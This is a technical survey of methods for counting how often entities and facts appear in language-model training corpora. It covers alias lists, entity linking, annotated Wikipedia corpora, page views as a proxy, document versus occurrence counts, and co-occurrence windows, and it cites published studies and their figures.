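### Alias lists

The simplest way to avoid missing mentions is to count every known name and add the counts. Chan and colleagues do this for countries, so their count for the United States includes "U.S.A." and "the U.S." This works well for countries because most have only a few names, and those names are well known. However, some names contain others. Every "United States of America" also matches "United States", so adding the two counts would count it twice. With exact search, the researcher can avoid this by leaving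 out any name that contains a shorter one on the list.

For entities in general, lists of names usually come from Wikidata or Wikipedia. Wikidata is a knowledge base that gives every entity an identifier and lists its other names. Wikipedia has redirects, which are page titles that forward the reader to an article under another title. "NYT" leads to *The New York Times*, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" to Stevie Wonder, and the mistaken "Christian Ronaldo" to Cristiano Ronaldo. Some redirects aren't names for the article's subject. A book's title may lead to the article about its author, and treating the title as an alias would count mentions of the book as mentions of the author.

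Both sources include rarely used names and omit common ones. For example, Wikidata's aliases for the city of Buffalo include "The Queen City" and "City of Light", which are also nicknames of other cities. "City of Light" is far better known as a name for Paris. Plain "Buffalo" isn't on the list. Adding it would greatly improve recall, but it would also add thousands of matches for the team and the animal.

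Lemmatization reduces each word to its dictionary form, so it combines the inflected forms of a word but not different names for the same entity. It's useful for ordinary words, such as "city" and "cities", and for names in languages that inflect them. In Polish, "in Warsaw" is "w Warszawie", which an exact search for "Warszawa" misses. Lemmatization helps little with English names because they rarely change form, and a lemmatizer that doesn't recognize names can turn "Bills" into "bill" and "Jobs" into "job".

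### Entity linking

An entity linker uses the surrounding words to decide what a name refers to. It marks the stretches of text that could be names, finds the knowledge base entries each could refer to, and picks the entry that best fits the context. For example, it can link "Buffalo" to the team in one sentence and to the city in the next.

The use of linkers to explain what language models know goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). They ran DBpedia Spotlight, an open-source linker from 2011, over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored the IDs of the documents that mention it, so they could quickly count how many documents mention one entity or two together.

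They then linked the questions in two quiz datasets. A short question gives a linker little context, so they first joined each question to all its accepted answers, which made the linking more accurate. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the result is a pair of entities, Dante Alighieri and Florence, and the count for the question is the number of documents that mention both. They discarded questions for which the linker found no entity and questions with a count of zero, since a zero was probably a linking error.

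To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions. In 33 percent of cases the document contained enough information to answer the question, and in another 27 percent it contained something relevant. They therefore put the precision at about 60 percent, which with a sample of 300 is accurate to within 5 or 6 points. This isn't the linker's precision, because some of the failures are documents that mention both entities but don't say how they are related. The check also provides no estimate of recall, because it covered only documents that the pipeline had found.

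In a separate test, researchers removed the matching documents for a sample of questions from the training data and trained a model again. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the pipeline finds documents that help the model answer. The original and retrained models both did poorly on questions with few matching documents, so the test can't show whether the linker handles rare entities well.

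*LLMAEL* (2024) notes that entity linkers tend to do well on frequent entities and poorly on infrequent ones, because they have seen few examples of the latter. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) also describes obscure entities as a persistent difficulty. The error in a count would then depend on the entity's frequency, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. Suppose that precision is constant, but recall is 20 percent for an entity with 100 mentions and 80 percent for one with 10,000. The linker correctly finds 20 mentions of the first and 8,000 of the second, so the second appears to be 400 times as frequent instead of 100 times.

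Such an error stretches the log axis. If the stretch is even, the points still lie along a line and the Pearson correlation doesn't change. A rank correlation doesn't change as long as the entities stay in the same order. But the slope and any threshold do change. Recall can fall to zero for the rarest entities, and researchers drop these entities. Dropping them doesn't fix subtler undercounts. If the linker found only two of an entity's 50 mentions, the entity stays in the data with a count of two.

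Kandpal and colleagues also compared their counts across corpora. For the same quiz questions, the rank correlation was 0.95 between the Pile and C4, a filtered web corpus, and 0.87 between the Pile and Wikipedia. Nik Khah found a much lower correlation, 0.15, for sentences from novels. Two large corpora can apparently mention the same people and places in similar proportions even if they contain different copies of the same books. However, some of the agreement could come from the method, because the same linker processed all the corpora. If it regularly confuses one name with another, it inflates the same counts in every corpus.

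### A corpus with annotated mentions

With Wikipedia text, a linker doesn't have to do all the work. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated the entities in the whole English Wikipedia and trained 12 language models on it, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters. The annotations have three sources:

- **Hyperlinks.** When an editor links "Buffalo Bills" to the team's article, the entity is practically certain. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in an article, so most later mentions have no link.
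- **Entity linking.** A newer linker, ReFinED, compares the context of each name with short descriptions of the candidate entities. It finds direct mentions that have no hyperlink.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another model groups all the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the Bills", "the team" and "their". If a hyperlink or the linker has identified one of them, the program assigns the same entity to the rest.

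The program matches mentions to entities in whole documents before it splits the documents into training sequences. If the first sequence contains "Joshua Allen" and the second only "Allen", the program can still assign the second mention to the right person.

The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens and about 400 million mentions. Hyperlinks identify 115 million of these mentions, entity linking 203 million and coreference 310 million, with many found by more than one source. The first two cover at most 318 million, so at least 82 million mentions come from coreference alone. A count of explicit names would miss those mentions, which are about a fifth of the total.

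Gottesman and colleagues compared their annotations with string search on 1,000 entities. For each entity and method, they took up to 100 random training sequences from those that the method had found, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each one really mentioned the entity. This is what the methods accept for the city of Buffalo, and how precise they were when the number of retrieved sequences was large:

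| Method | Examples of what it accepts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMEnt's annotations | "Buffalo", "the Queen City", "this city", "his hometown" | At least 97% |
| Standard name, capitals must match | "Buffalo, New York" | 84% |
| Standard name and Wikidata aliases, capitals ignored | "buffalo, ny", "the queen city", "city of light" | 27% |

The second method is close to what infini-gram does. LMEnt's annotations found more correct sequences than string search for 66.3 to 80.4 percent of the entities, depending on the string method. Adding Wikidata's aliases made string search worse, whether or not it was case-sensitive, because the false matches outweighed the additional correct ones. String search sometimes found fewer than ten sequences for a very common entity.

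This comparison measures precision more than recall. When both methods find over 100 sequences for an entity, the one with more correct results in a sample of 100 wins, so missed mentions affect the result only for rarer entities. The judge also had instructions to accept only a name or a standard part of one, and it saw only a short stretch of text around each mention. Coreference could hardly improve the score under these rules, and leaving it out had little effect.

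Gottesman and colleagues also checked 112 of the annotations by hand and found three errors, or 2.7 percent. In one, the linker had linked a piece of music called "Ansikte mot ansikte" to the Ingmar Bergman film *Face to Face*. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could be from about 0.6 to nearly 8 percent.

The method is hard to extend to the corpora of larger models. Web pages have few links to Wikipedia, which are the linker's most reliable source. Annotating Wikipedia took eight H100 graphics processors five days. OLMo-mix-1124 is over 1,000 times as large, so the same processors would need about 15 years. Researchers who want exact entity counts can study the LMEnt models instead, but these are small and have learned few facts. They correctly answer at most 7.4 percent of the questions in PopQA, which are mostly about obscure entities, compared with 10.4 percent for the first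 OLMo 1B.

Gottesman and colleagues also used the annotations to test whether a model learns as much about the Buffalo Bills from "the team" as from their name. For each question, they took the training steps in which the subject and the answer appeared together and calculated the share in which the text named both. For facts that appeared more than ten times, this share was higher when the model answered correctly. The difference was largest for facts that appeared over 1,000 times, and there was no difference for the rarest facts. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that giving pronouns the same weight as names overstates exposure.

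### Entity frequency or surface frequency?

A researcher who prompts a model with "NYT" can relate its answer to the surface frequency of "NYT" or to the entity frequency of *The New York Times*, which includes mentions under all its names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues compared the two in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, using RedirectQA, a dataset that asks for the same fact using different names for the same entity.

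The dataset contains 14,672 facts from Wikidata, each with a subject, one of 16 relations and an answer. The subject's canonical name is the title of its Wikipedia article, and its other names come from redirects to that article. Redirects were kept only if they belonged to one of 33 categories, selected by hand, that contain names or misspellings, and any redirect that was also the English label of another entity was removed. Each combination of a fact and a name is a surface instance. There are 30,560 surface instances, 14,672 with the canonical name and 15,888 with a redirect. Each surface instance became two questions with different wording.

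Nishida and colleagues put these questions to 13 models: four Pythia, four OLMo 2 and two OpenSciRef models, plus Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Whether a model answered correctly often depended on the name used. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test on 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 23.7 percent of cases. Usually the canonical name led to the right answer, but in 608 pairs only the other name did. Differences in spelling and accents caused far fewer problems than aliases and abbreviations. Initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult.

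Nishida and colleagues followed Kandpal and colleagues and ran the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight over the Pile and a random tenth of the documents in OLMo-mix-1124. Entity frequency is the number of mentions that the linker assigned to the entity. Surface frequency is the number of those mentions that use the exact form in the question. An exact-match count of the same string would also include mentions of other entities with that name.

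They then removed every instance for which either frequency was zero, and few were left:

| Corpus | Surface instances before | Surface instances after | Facts after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | 30,560 | 4,284 (14%) | 2,112 |
| OLMo-mix-1124, 10% sample | 30,560 | 4,356 (14%) | 2,147 |

The frequency results cover about one instance in seven, and the missing ones are mostly rare names or names that the linker can't recognize. Sampling a tenth of the documents also removes some, because an entity that appears in only five documents has a 59 percent chance of being left out of the sample.

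Entity frequency and surface frequency are strongly related, because the mentions under one name are part of the total. A plain correlation can't tell which of them matters. Nishida and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how two quantities are related after removing what a third can predict about each of them. If $E$ is log entity frequency, $S$ is log surface frequency and $A$ is accuracy, then

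$$r_{EA \mid S} = \frac{r_{EA} - r_{ES}\, r_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ES}^2)(1 - r_{SA}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ on the right is a plain correlation between two of them. These are the results for Pythia-12B:

| Name in the question | Entity frequency, plain | Surface frequency, plain | Entity frequency, controlling for surface | Surface frequency, controlling for entity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.148 | −0.009 |
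| Redirect | 0.196 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.064 |

Solving the formula for $r_{ES}$ gives a correlation between the two frequencies of about 0.83 for canonical names and 0.46 for redirects. For canonical names, surface frequency therefore predicts accuracy only because it correlates with entity frequency. For redirects, surface frequency improves the prediction even when entity frequency is known, though it contributes less than entity frequency does.

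The pattern for canonical names holds for all ten models with known training data. The partial correlation ranges from 0.102 to 0.197 for entity frequency and from −0.084 to 0.010 for surface frequency. The results for redirects vary more. In OLMo 2 32B, the partial correlation is 0.065 for entity frequency and 0.114 for surface frequency, so the frequency of the specific name is the better predictor. When Nishida and colleagues kept only redirects with a surface frequency above 10, the effect of surface frequency was no longer significant in the Pythia models but remained significant in OLMo 2.

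All these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.148 accounts for about 2 percent of the remaining variance in accuracy. This is partly because each instance has only two questions, so its accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Averages over many facts would give much higher correlations.

This is a good argument for counting all of an entity's names when the prompts use canonical names. Models seem to learn about an entity, at least to some extent, from text that uses its other names. When the prompts use aliases or abbreviations, it makes sense to report both entity frequency and surface frequency. However, a partial correlation favors whichever quantity is measured more accurately, and surface frequency depends on exactly where the linker draws the boundaries of a name. If it marks "New York Times" without "The", the mention counts towards the entity but not towards the canonical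 name. Some of the advantage of entity frequency may come from this measurement error.

It's also unclear whether the result carries over to a model's internals. Nishida and colleagues measured whether answers were right, and state that they didn't examine internal representations. Merullo and colleagues did examine them, but they counted exact token sequences, which is close to counting surface frequency. A linear relational embedding starts from the hidden state at the last token of the subject, which could depend on how often the model has processed that particular name. Asking the model whether two names belong together doesn't answer this question either. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?", its balanced accuracy was 52 percent, barely above chance.

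### Wikipedia page views

Many studies use the page views of an entity's Wikipedia article instead of counting its mentions. Page views are free, unaffected by ambiguous names and available even when the training data is secret. Studies usually take them from PopQA, a dataset that Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). An earlier dataset, EntityQuestions, used the number of hyperlinks to an article in the same way.

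Using page views to estimate frequency assumes that people read about the same things they write about. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), for example, takes page views to be roughly proportional to frequency in web text. It finds that the number of page views above which a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly falls as models get larger. How much the corresponding frequency falls depends on the assumption of proportionality. If frequency grew only with the square root of page views, a hundredfold drop in the page-view threshold would be a tenfold drop in frequency.

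Direct tests of the assumption give very different answers:

| Source | What it compares with popularity | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* | Mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles | 0.35 |
| *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* | Occurrences of 525 concepts in the Pile | 0.81 |
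| *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* | Probability that 22 models assign to the name | 0.70 on average, from 0.51 to 0.85 |

The low figure, from *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), is based on a sample of only about 100 million tokens. Many entities must have very few mentions in so little text, so chance strongly affects their order. The figure also relies on string matching, with all the errors described above.

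The high figure has a different weakness. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the game *Dark Souls* among its least popular concepts, with a popularity score of 27 and 49 occurrences in the Pile. Both numbers are surprisingly low for such a well-known game. The list uses the name "Dark Souls (video game)", which hardly anyone writes outside Wikipedia. If this unusual title lowered both numbers, they agree for a reason unrelated to the game's popularity.

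*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the tokens in a name instead of corpus counts. This average also depends on how predictable the words are, so a name made of common words that often occur together can score high even if the entity is obscure.

Even an accurate popularity score would miss things that a count can capture. Page views are the same for every corpus and checkpoint, so they can't explain why a model learned a fact between two checkpoints. They are recorded per article, so they can't distinguish "NYT" from "The New York Times". They may also cover a different period from the corpus. The Pile dates from 2020, so someone who became famous in 2022 can have millions of page views and almost no mentions in it. Even when the dates match, a small town may appear in thousands of addresses and local news reports although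 few people look it up.

Gottesman and colleagues compared page views with entity counts as predictors of accuracy on PopQA. The best predictor was the number of training sequences that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of the page views of either one. This also held for Pythia-1.4B and OLMo 2 1B, which were trained on far more than Wikipedia. For models whose training data is secret, entity counts from Wikipedia text may therefore be a better substitute than page views.

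## Counting occurrences, documents and pairs of terms

After finding an entity's mentions, a researcher must decide what to count. Suppose two entities each have 1,000 mentions in a corpus. One is a regional bank that appears once in each of 1,000 news articles. The other is the hero of some little-known novels, who appears 100 times in each of ten documents. Each of these documents is 20,480 tokens long, so it fills ten training sequences of 2,048 tokens, with ten mentions in each sequence.

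| Unit | Bank | Hero | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrences | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Training sequences | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Documents | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

All three rows are correct counts of the same text. Switching from occurrences to documents moves the hero two units left on a base-10 log axis but doesn't move the bank. An error that differs this much between entities can change a correlation.

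The model's exposure to each entity is 1,000 by definition, so only the occurrence count measures it correctly. But the model may not learn the same amount from every mention. Once a name has appeared a few times in a training sequence, the model can predict it by copying it from earlier text, so later mentions probably change the weights less. This is a reason to count sequences or documents. On the other hand, a novel gives a lot of information about its hero, while most of the 1,000 articles might mention the bank only as the sponsor of a football match.

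Clustered mentions also make sampled counts unreliable. A random tenth of the documents will contain roughly 100 mentions of the bank, usually between 80 and 120. The hero has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. Otherwise, his mentions come in batches of 100. Multiplying by ten to estimate his total therefore gives 0, 1,000, 2,000 or more. Nishida and colleagues' frequencies for OLMo-mix-1124 come from a sample of this kind.

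### Contextual diversity in human readers

Psychologists have studied the same choice between counting a word's occurrences and counting the documents that contain it. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and the usual explanation was that every encounter with a word makes it easier to recognize. Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006), in *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, tested whether recognition speed depends instead on the number of different contexts in which a person has met the word. They called this number contextual diversity and measured it by document frequency.

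Adelman and colleagues used six existing sets of response times from people who either read words aloud or decided whether a string of letters was a word. Four of the sets cover about 2,800 one-syllable words, and the other two cover nearly 40,000 words. The researchers took occurrence counts and document counts from three corpora, converted them to logarithms and controlled for other properties of the words, such as their length. In all 18 combinations of response times and corpus, adding the document count to the occurrence count improved the prediction of response times. Once the document count was included, a higher occurrence count never predicted faster responses, and in six combinations it predicted slower ones.

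| Corpus | Texts | Mean length in tokens | Extra variance explained by document count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School texts (TASA, 12th grade) | 28,882 | 286 | 0.09% to 0.64% |
| Brown corpus | 500 | 2,030 | 0.19% to 2.37% |
| British National Corpus, written part | 3,144 | 26,892 | 0.91% to 5.69% |

The ranges cover the six sets of response times. In each set, the document count adds the most in the corpus with the longest texts and the least in the corpus with the shortest. This makes sense because few words can occur many times in a 286-token sample, so the two counts are nearly the same for such short texts. The corpora differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that the choice between counting occurrences and counting documents matters most for corpora with long documents.

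These effects are small and the two counts are highly correlated, but document frequency isn't just a less noisy measure of how common a word is. A single odd text can greatly inflate an occurrence count but adds only one to a document count. Even so, when Adelman and colleagues split each corpus into random halves 100 times, the occurrence counts in one half predicted those in the other half slightly better than the document counts did (0.972 against 0.955 in the British National Corpus).

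They also divided each word's document count by its occurrence count, which shows how strongly the word clusters. The correlation of this ratio between corpora was 0.36 to 0.49. Clustering is therefore partly a stable property of a word, and a larger corpus won't eliminate the difference between the two counts. *The Children and Young People's Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)*, a database of words from children's books, gives character names as an example of words that are very common in a few texts and rare in the rest. It lists the number of sentences and the number of books that contain each word.

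Later research mostly agrees with Adelman and colleagues. *The effects of contextual diversity on lexical processing* (Norman, Taylor and Rodd, 2025) reviews 145 experiments. For tasks that depend on a word's form, such as reading it aloud, it found 81 reports of an advantage for high-diversity words, 20 of no effect and none of an advantage for low-diversity words. For tasks that depend on a word's meaning, the results were mixed, with benefits of both low and high diversity. *Contextual diversity facilitates learning new words in the classroom* extends the high-diversity advantage from recognizing words to learning them.

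That limits what the evidence can tell us about language models, even apart from the differences between models and people. A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" needs information about Miles Davis, so the task seems closer to the meaning of a word than to its form. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether occurrences or documents better predict what a model learns. One could insert made-up people into a training corpus, giving some of them 1,000 mentions in 1,000 documents and others 1,000 mentions in ten, with the same facts in both cases. A weaker test, which requires no new training, is to calculate partial correlations for the two counts with an existing model, as Nishida and colleagues did for entity frequency and surface frequency.

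### Dispersion and burstiness

Researchers don't have to choose a single count. They can report how often an entity occurs and add a second number for how its mentions are distributed. Corpus linguists call this second quantity dispersion. To calculate one common version, divide the corpus into parts. If $o_i$ is the share of the entity's mentions that fall in part $i$, and $e_i$ is that part's share of the whole corpus, then

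$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |o_i - e_i|$$

A value of 1 means the mentions are distributed in proportion to the size of the parts, and a value near 0 means they are concentrated in a small part of the corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of 1,000 equally long documents. The bank has one mention in each, so $o_i = e_i$ everywhere and $D = 1$. The hero has a tenth of his mentions in each of ten documents, which each make up a thousandth of the corpus. These ten contribute $10 \times 0.099 = 0.99$ to the sum and the other 990 contribute $990 \times 0.001 = 0.99$, so $D = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$.

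This doesn't work if the parts are the documents of a pretraining corpus. In a corpus of a billion equally long documents, the bank appears in one millionth of them, so its dispersion is 0.000001. The hero's is even lower, but both are practically zero. The parts need to be much larger. One measure in Norman and colleagues' review uses the broad types of text, or registers, in an American English corpus. For the Pile, the 22 sources would be a natural choice.

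Burstiness is simpler and needs no division into parts. It is the number of occurrences divided by the number of documents that contain the entity, so it is 1 for the bank and 100 for the hero. It also fits well with a log scale:

$$\log(\text{occurrences}) = \log(\text{documents}) + \log(\text{burstiness})$$

Multiplying a term's document frequency by its burstiness, the average number of occurrences in documents that contain it, gives the occurrence count, so a researcher who reports the first two also provides the third. If she uses both to predict a property of a model, she can use the coefficient for burstiness to tell whether repeated mentions in the same document improve the prediction. If the coefficient is zero, document frequency is enough.

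None of these numbers measures how much the documents differ from each other. Norman and colleagues give the example of "perjury" and "horrific", which occur in a similar number of contexts, even though "perjury" is almost always about legal proceedings and people call all sorts of things horrific. Similarly, 1,000 articles about one scandal at the bank count the same as 1,000 articles on unrelated subjects.

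### Counting facts as pairs of terms

Facts are harder to count than entities because the same fact can be stated in many ways. "Paris is the capital of France", "the French capital, Paris" and "France is governed from Paris" share few words apart from the names. Researchers therefore look for texts that contain both the subject and the object of a fact, and assume that these texts express the relation between them. This assumption, called distant supervision, comes from research on extracting facts from text, where researchers use it to produce training examples without labeling them by hand.

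The check that Merullo and colleagues cite for this assumption comes from Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, in *T-REx* (2018). They matched facts from Wikidata with the sentences of 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, which are the introductions of articles. They identified entities with DBpedia Spotlight, the linker that Kandpal and colleagues later used, and tried three rules for deciding that a sentence states a fact:

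- **AllEnt** accepts any sentence that mentions both entities, by name or by pronoun.
- **SPO** also requires a word or phrase for the relation, such as "capital".
- **NoSub** assumes that every sentence is about the main subject of the article, even if it doesn't mention it. The sentence only has to name the other entity.

Elsahar and colleagues then took 2,600 matches from 700 abstracts and had at least five people judge each one. A match was correct only if the text explicitly stated the fact.

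| Rule | All relations | Capital | Shares border with | Spouse | Date of birth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllEnt | 88% | 40% | 14% | 75% | 100% |
| SPO | 95.7% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| NoSub | 97.8% | No data | No data | 100% | 100% |

The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as 97.8 percent, which is the figure for NoSub. Counting pairs of terms is much more like AllEnt, which was right 88 percent of the time on average, but its accuracy varied widely between relations. For capitals, most of the matches were wrong. Elsahar and colleagues give the example "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland", which names a country and its capital but doesn't say that Dublin is the capital. People often add the country to the name of a city, so these false matches must be very common. For neighbouring countries, only one match in seven mentioned the border, since they also appear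 together for other reasons, such as wars, trade and football.

If the matcher misses nothing, a precision of 40 percent makes a count 2.5 times too high, and a precision of 14 percent makes it seven times too high. On a base-10 log axis, these errors are 0.40 and 0.85. Differences in error between relations matter for Merullo and colleagues because each point in their main comparison is a relation. These differences are probably too small to create the correlation by themselves, since the relations' average counts differ much more. In OLMo's training data, stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average, while other relations average thousands.

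Accuracy is probably lower than 88 percent for whole pages from the open web, because Wikipedia abstracts are short, factual and mostly about one subject. When Kandpal and colleagues checked shared documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the quiz question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their documents were longer and their facts were different.

*WebIE* uses a second model to remove false matches from C4 sentences. It first links the entities in each sentence to Wikidata and finds the pairs that have a relation there. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, then filters out facts that the sentence doesn't express. The resulting dataset has 1.6 million sentences. For a pretraining corpus, it would make sense to run the filter on a random sample of each relation's matches to estimate what fraction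 are correct.

False matches may still help the model. To complete "The capital of Ireland is", it has to give "Dublin" a higher probability than any other word, and a sentence about someone born in Dublin, Ireland, helps with that even though it doesn't mention a capital. If the model learns this way, the raw pair count could predict its answers better than a count of explicit statements.

### Sentences, training sequences and documents

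A co-occurrence count also depends on the window, the stretch of text in which both terms have to appear. It can be a sentence, a training sequence or a document. Here is how four invented texts contribute to the count for Finland and Helsinki, assuming training sequences of 2,048 tokens:

| Text | Sentences | Training sequences | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short article: "Finland became independent in 1917. Its capital is Helsinki." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
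| Report of 10,000 tokens that names Finland only on its first page and Helsinki only on its last | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| History of 10,000 tokens, split into five sequences, each with two sentences that name both | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Two short articles in the same sequence, one naming only Finland and the other only Helsinki | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The first text states the fact clearly, but a sentence count misses it because the second sentence has "its" instead of "Finland's". Elsahar and colleagues point out that a paragraph usually names its subject once, at the beginning, and then refers to it by pronouns, which is why they designed NoSub. Sentence counts therefore miss many real statements, particularly in texts that are entirely about the subject.

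Document counts have the opposite problem. In the report in the second row, the two place names appear many pages apart, and the model never processes them together. Even in short documents, the names may be unrelated. An online shop's page might have a menu of every country and a Helsinki address at the bottom, so it contains both names but no information about Finland.

The case in the last row can occur only when the training program puts several documents in one sequence. The match is accidental, but the model still processed both names together unless the developers prevented it from using text from one document to predict another. Merullo and colleagues count this case as a co-occurrence because they count any two terms in the same sequence.

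A simple calculation gives an idea of how many matches arise by chance. Suppose that the two names have $n_1$ and $n_2$ mentions, scattered at random over a corpus of $T$ tokens, and that each window has $w$ tokens. There are $T/w$ windows. The first name appears in a share of about $n_1 w/T$ of them and the second in about $n_2 w/T$, as long as both shares are small. The expected number of windows with both is

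$$\frac{T}{w} \cdot \frac{n_1 w}{T} \cdot \frac{n_2 w}{T} = \frac{n_1 n_2 w}{T}$$

If two unrelated names each appear a million times in a corpus of a trillion tokens, the expected number of $w$-token windows containing both by chance is $w$. They would share about 25 sentences of 25 tokens, but about 2,000 training sequences of 2,048 tokens. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues found that linear representations form consistently in OLMo 7B once the subjects and objects of a relation share about 1,000 sequences on average. Chance matches hardly affect rare names, since two names with 1,000 mentions each would be expected to share only 0.002 sequences.

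Real mentions aren't scattered at random, so two names from the same field will share more windows than the formula predicts, and two from different fields will share fewer. The calculation still shows why long windows are risky for common names, and why researchers should compare the count with the number expected by chance. A quick check is to pair each subject with the wrong object, such as Finland with Lisbon. If the wrong pairs have nearly the same counts as the right ones, the count mostly measures how common the names are.

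Some pairs match in any window because one name contains the other. A plain string search finds "Mexico" in every sentence that contains "Mexico City", so it counts each of those sentences as mentioning both the country and its capital. It counts Finland and Helsinki together only when both names appear. The program should accept a pair only if the two matches don't overlap.

### How well sequences and documents agree

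Merullo and colleagues checked how much the choice between sequences and documents matters for their own data. For the final checkpoint of OLMo, they counted the subject–object pairs in whole documents with WIMBD and in training sequences with their own tool, Batch Search. The two counts had a correlation of 0.99, and the best-fitting line for the sequence count against the document count had a slope of 0.94. They explain that the slope is below 1 because many documents are longer than a training sequence, so WIMBD includes some pairs that the model never processed together.

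This is why they felt able to use WIMBD for GPT-J. The agreement is reassuring for the average of a relation with thousands of co-occurrences, but a slope near 1 doesn't mean that the two counts agree for every pair, because the slope combines effects that partly cancel out. Splitting a long document removes pairs whose names are far apart, but it also adds to the count if a pair appears in several of the resulting sequences, as in the Finnish history.

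Counts by document and by training sequence are most likely to differ for rare pairs. Suppose a star and its constellation appear together in 20 documents, but in six of these the names are too far apart to share a sequence. The count drops by 30 percent, from 20 to 14. Such a difference would barely affect the overall correlation in a comparison that runs from a handful of co-occurrences to hundreds of thousands. It matters if the researcher studies individual rare facts or wants to know how many exposures it takes the model to learn one.

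Very long documents also weaken the agreement. Books, court judgments and long reports can mention hundreds of people and places, nearly all of which form pairs in a document count. The comparison used OLMo's training data, so the result could differ for GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile and its different mix of sources. A researcher can check this without the original batches by cutting the documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens and counting again. The cuts will fall in different places than in training, but this should matter little on average.

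Both tools count a window once, even if the pair appears in it ten times, so neither gives an occurrence count, and the correlation of 0.99 between them can't show whether repeated mentions matter to a language model. Both methods also assume that a window containing both terms expresses the fact that relates them, so the correlation doesn't test that assumption. Merullo and colleagues caution that the assumption is less convincing for commonsense relations than for factual ones.

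### A sentence count and eight small models

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) chose the smallest of the three windows. They wanted to compare how many examples different kinds of language model need to learn a fact, so they trained the models themselves and counted how often each fact appeared in the training text.

The text was the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about five billion tokens. A program split it into sentences, lemmatized the words and ignored capitals. It counted one occurrence of a fact for each sentence that contained both the fact's subject and its object, under any of their aliases. For example, a sentence that describes the Boeing 747 as an airliner built by Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts as an occurrence of the fact that this company manufactures the plane. Christoph and colleagues accept that this method misses some statements,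 but assume that it is accurate enough to show which facts are more frequent.

Christoph and colleagues trained eight models for one pass over the whole text. They used four designs, each in a small version with about 200 million parameters and a medium version with about 400 million. GPT2 and Llama are transformers, the usual design for language models, while xLSTM and Mamba2 process text differently. They tested the models' knowledge of facts with BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions. For the capital of Uganda, a model processes "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and the same sentence with each of the other options, and the sentence it gives the highest probability is taken as its answer.

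They grouped the facts into buckets by the number of matching sentences. These are the results on either side of 1,024:

| Model | Parameters | Fewer than 1,024 sentences | 1,024 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2, small | 209 million | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT2, medium | 355 million | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, small | 208 million | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama, medium | 360 million | 32.7% | 85.4% |
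| xLSTM, small | 247 million | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| xLSTM, medium | 406 million | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, small | 172 million | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, medium | 432 million | 30.5% | 81.4% |

All eight models did far better on the frequent facts. The medium version beat the small one in every design on the less frequent facts, but only for GPT2 and xLSTM on the frequent ones. The results for frequent facts, in the right-hand column, are less certain because they cover few facts. Small GPT2 answered 28.0 percent of all questions correctly, which implies that only about 3 percent of the facts are in the frequent group. The less frequent group consists mostly of facts with very low counts, since the median fact falls in the bucket that starts at eight sentences.

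Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after $x$ matching sentences:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

$L_0$ is the share of errors that no amount of exposure removes, and $x_0$ determines the probability for a fact with no matches. Both are the same for all models, with best-fit values of $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly each model learns, and ranges from 0.084 for small GPT2 to 0.120 for medium Llama. For medium Llama, the formula gives a probability of 32 percent for a fact with eight matching sentences, 49 percent with 100 and 62 percent with 1,000.

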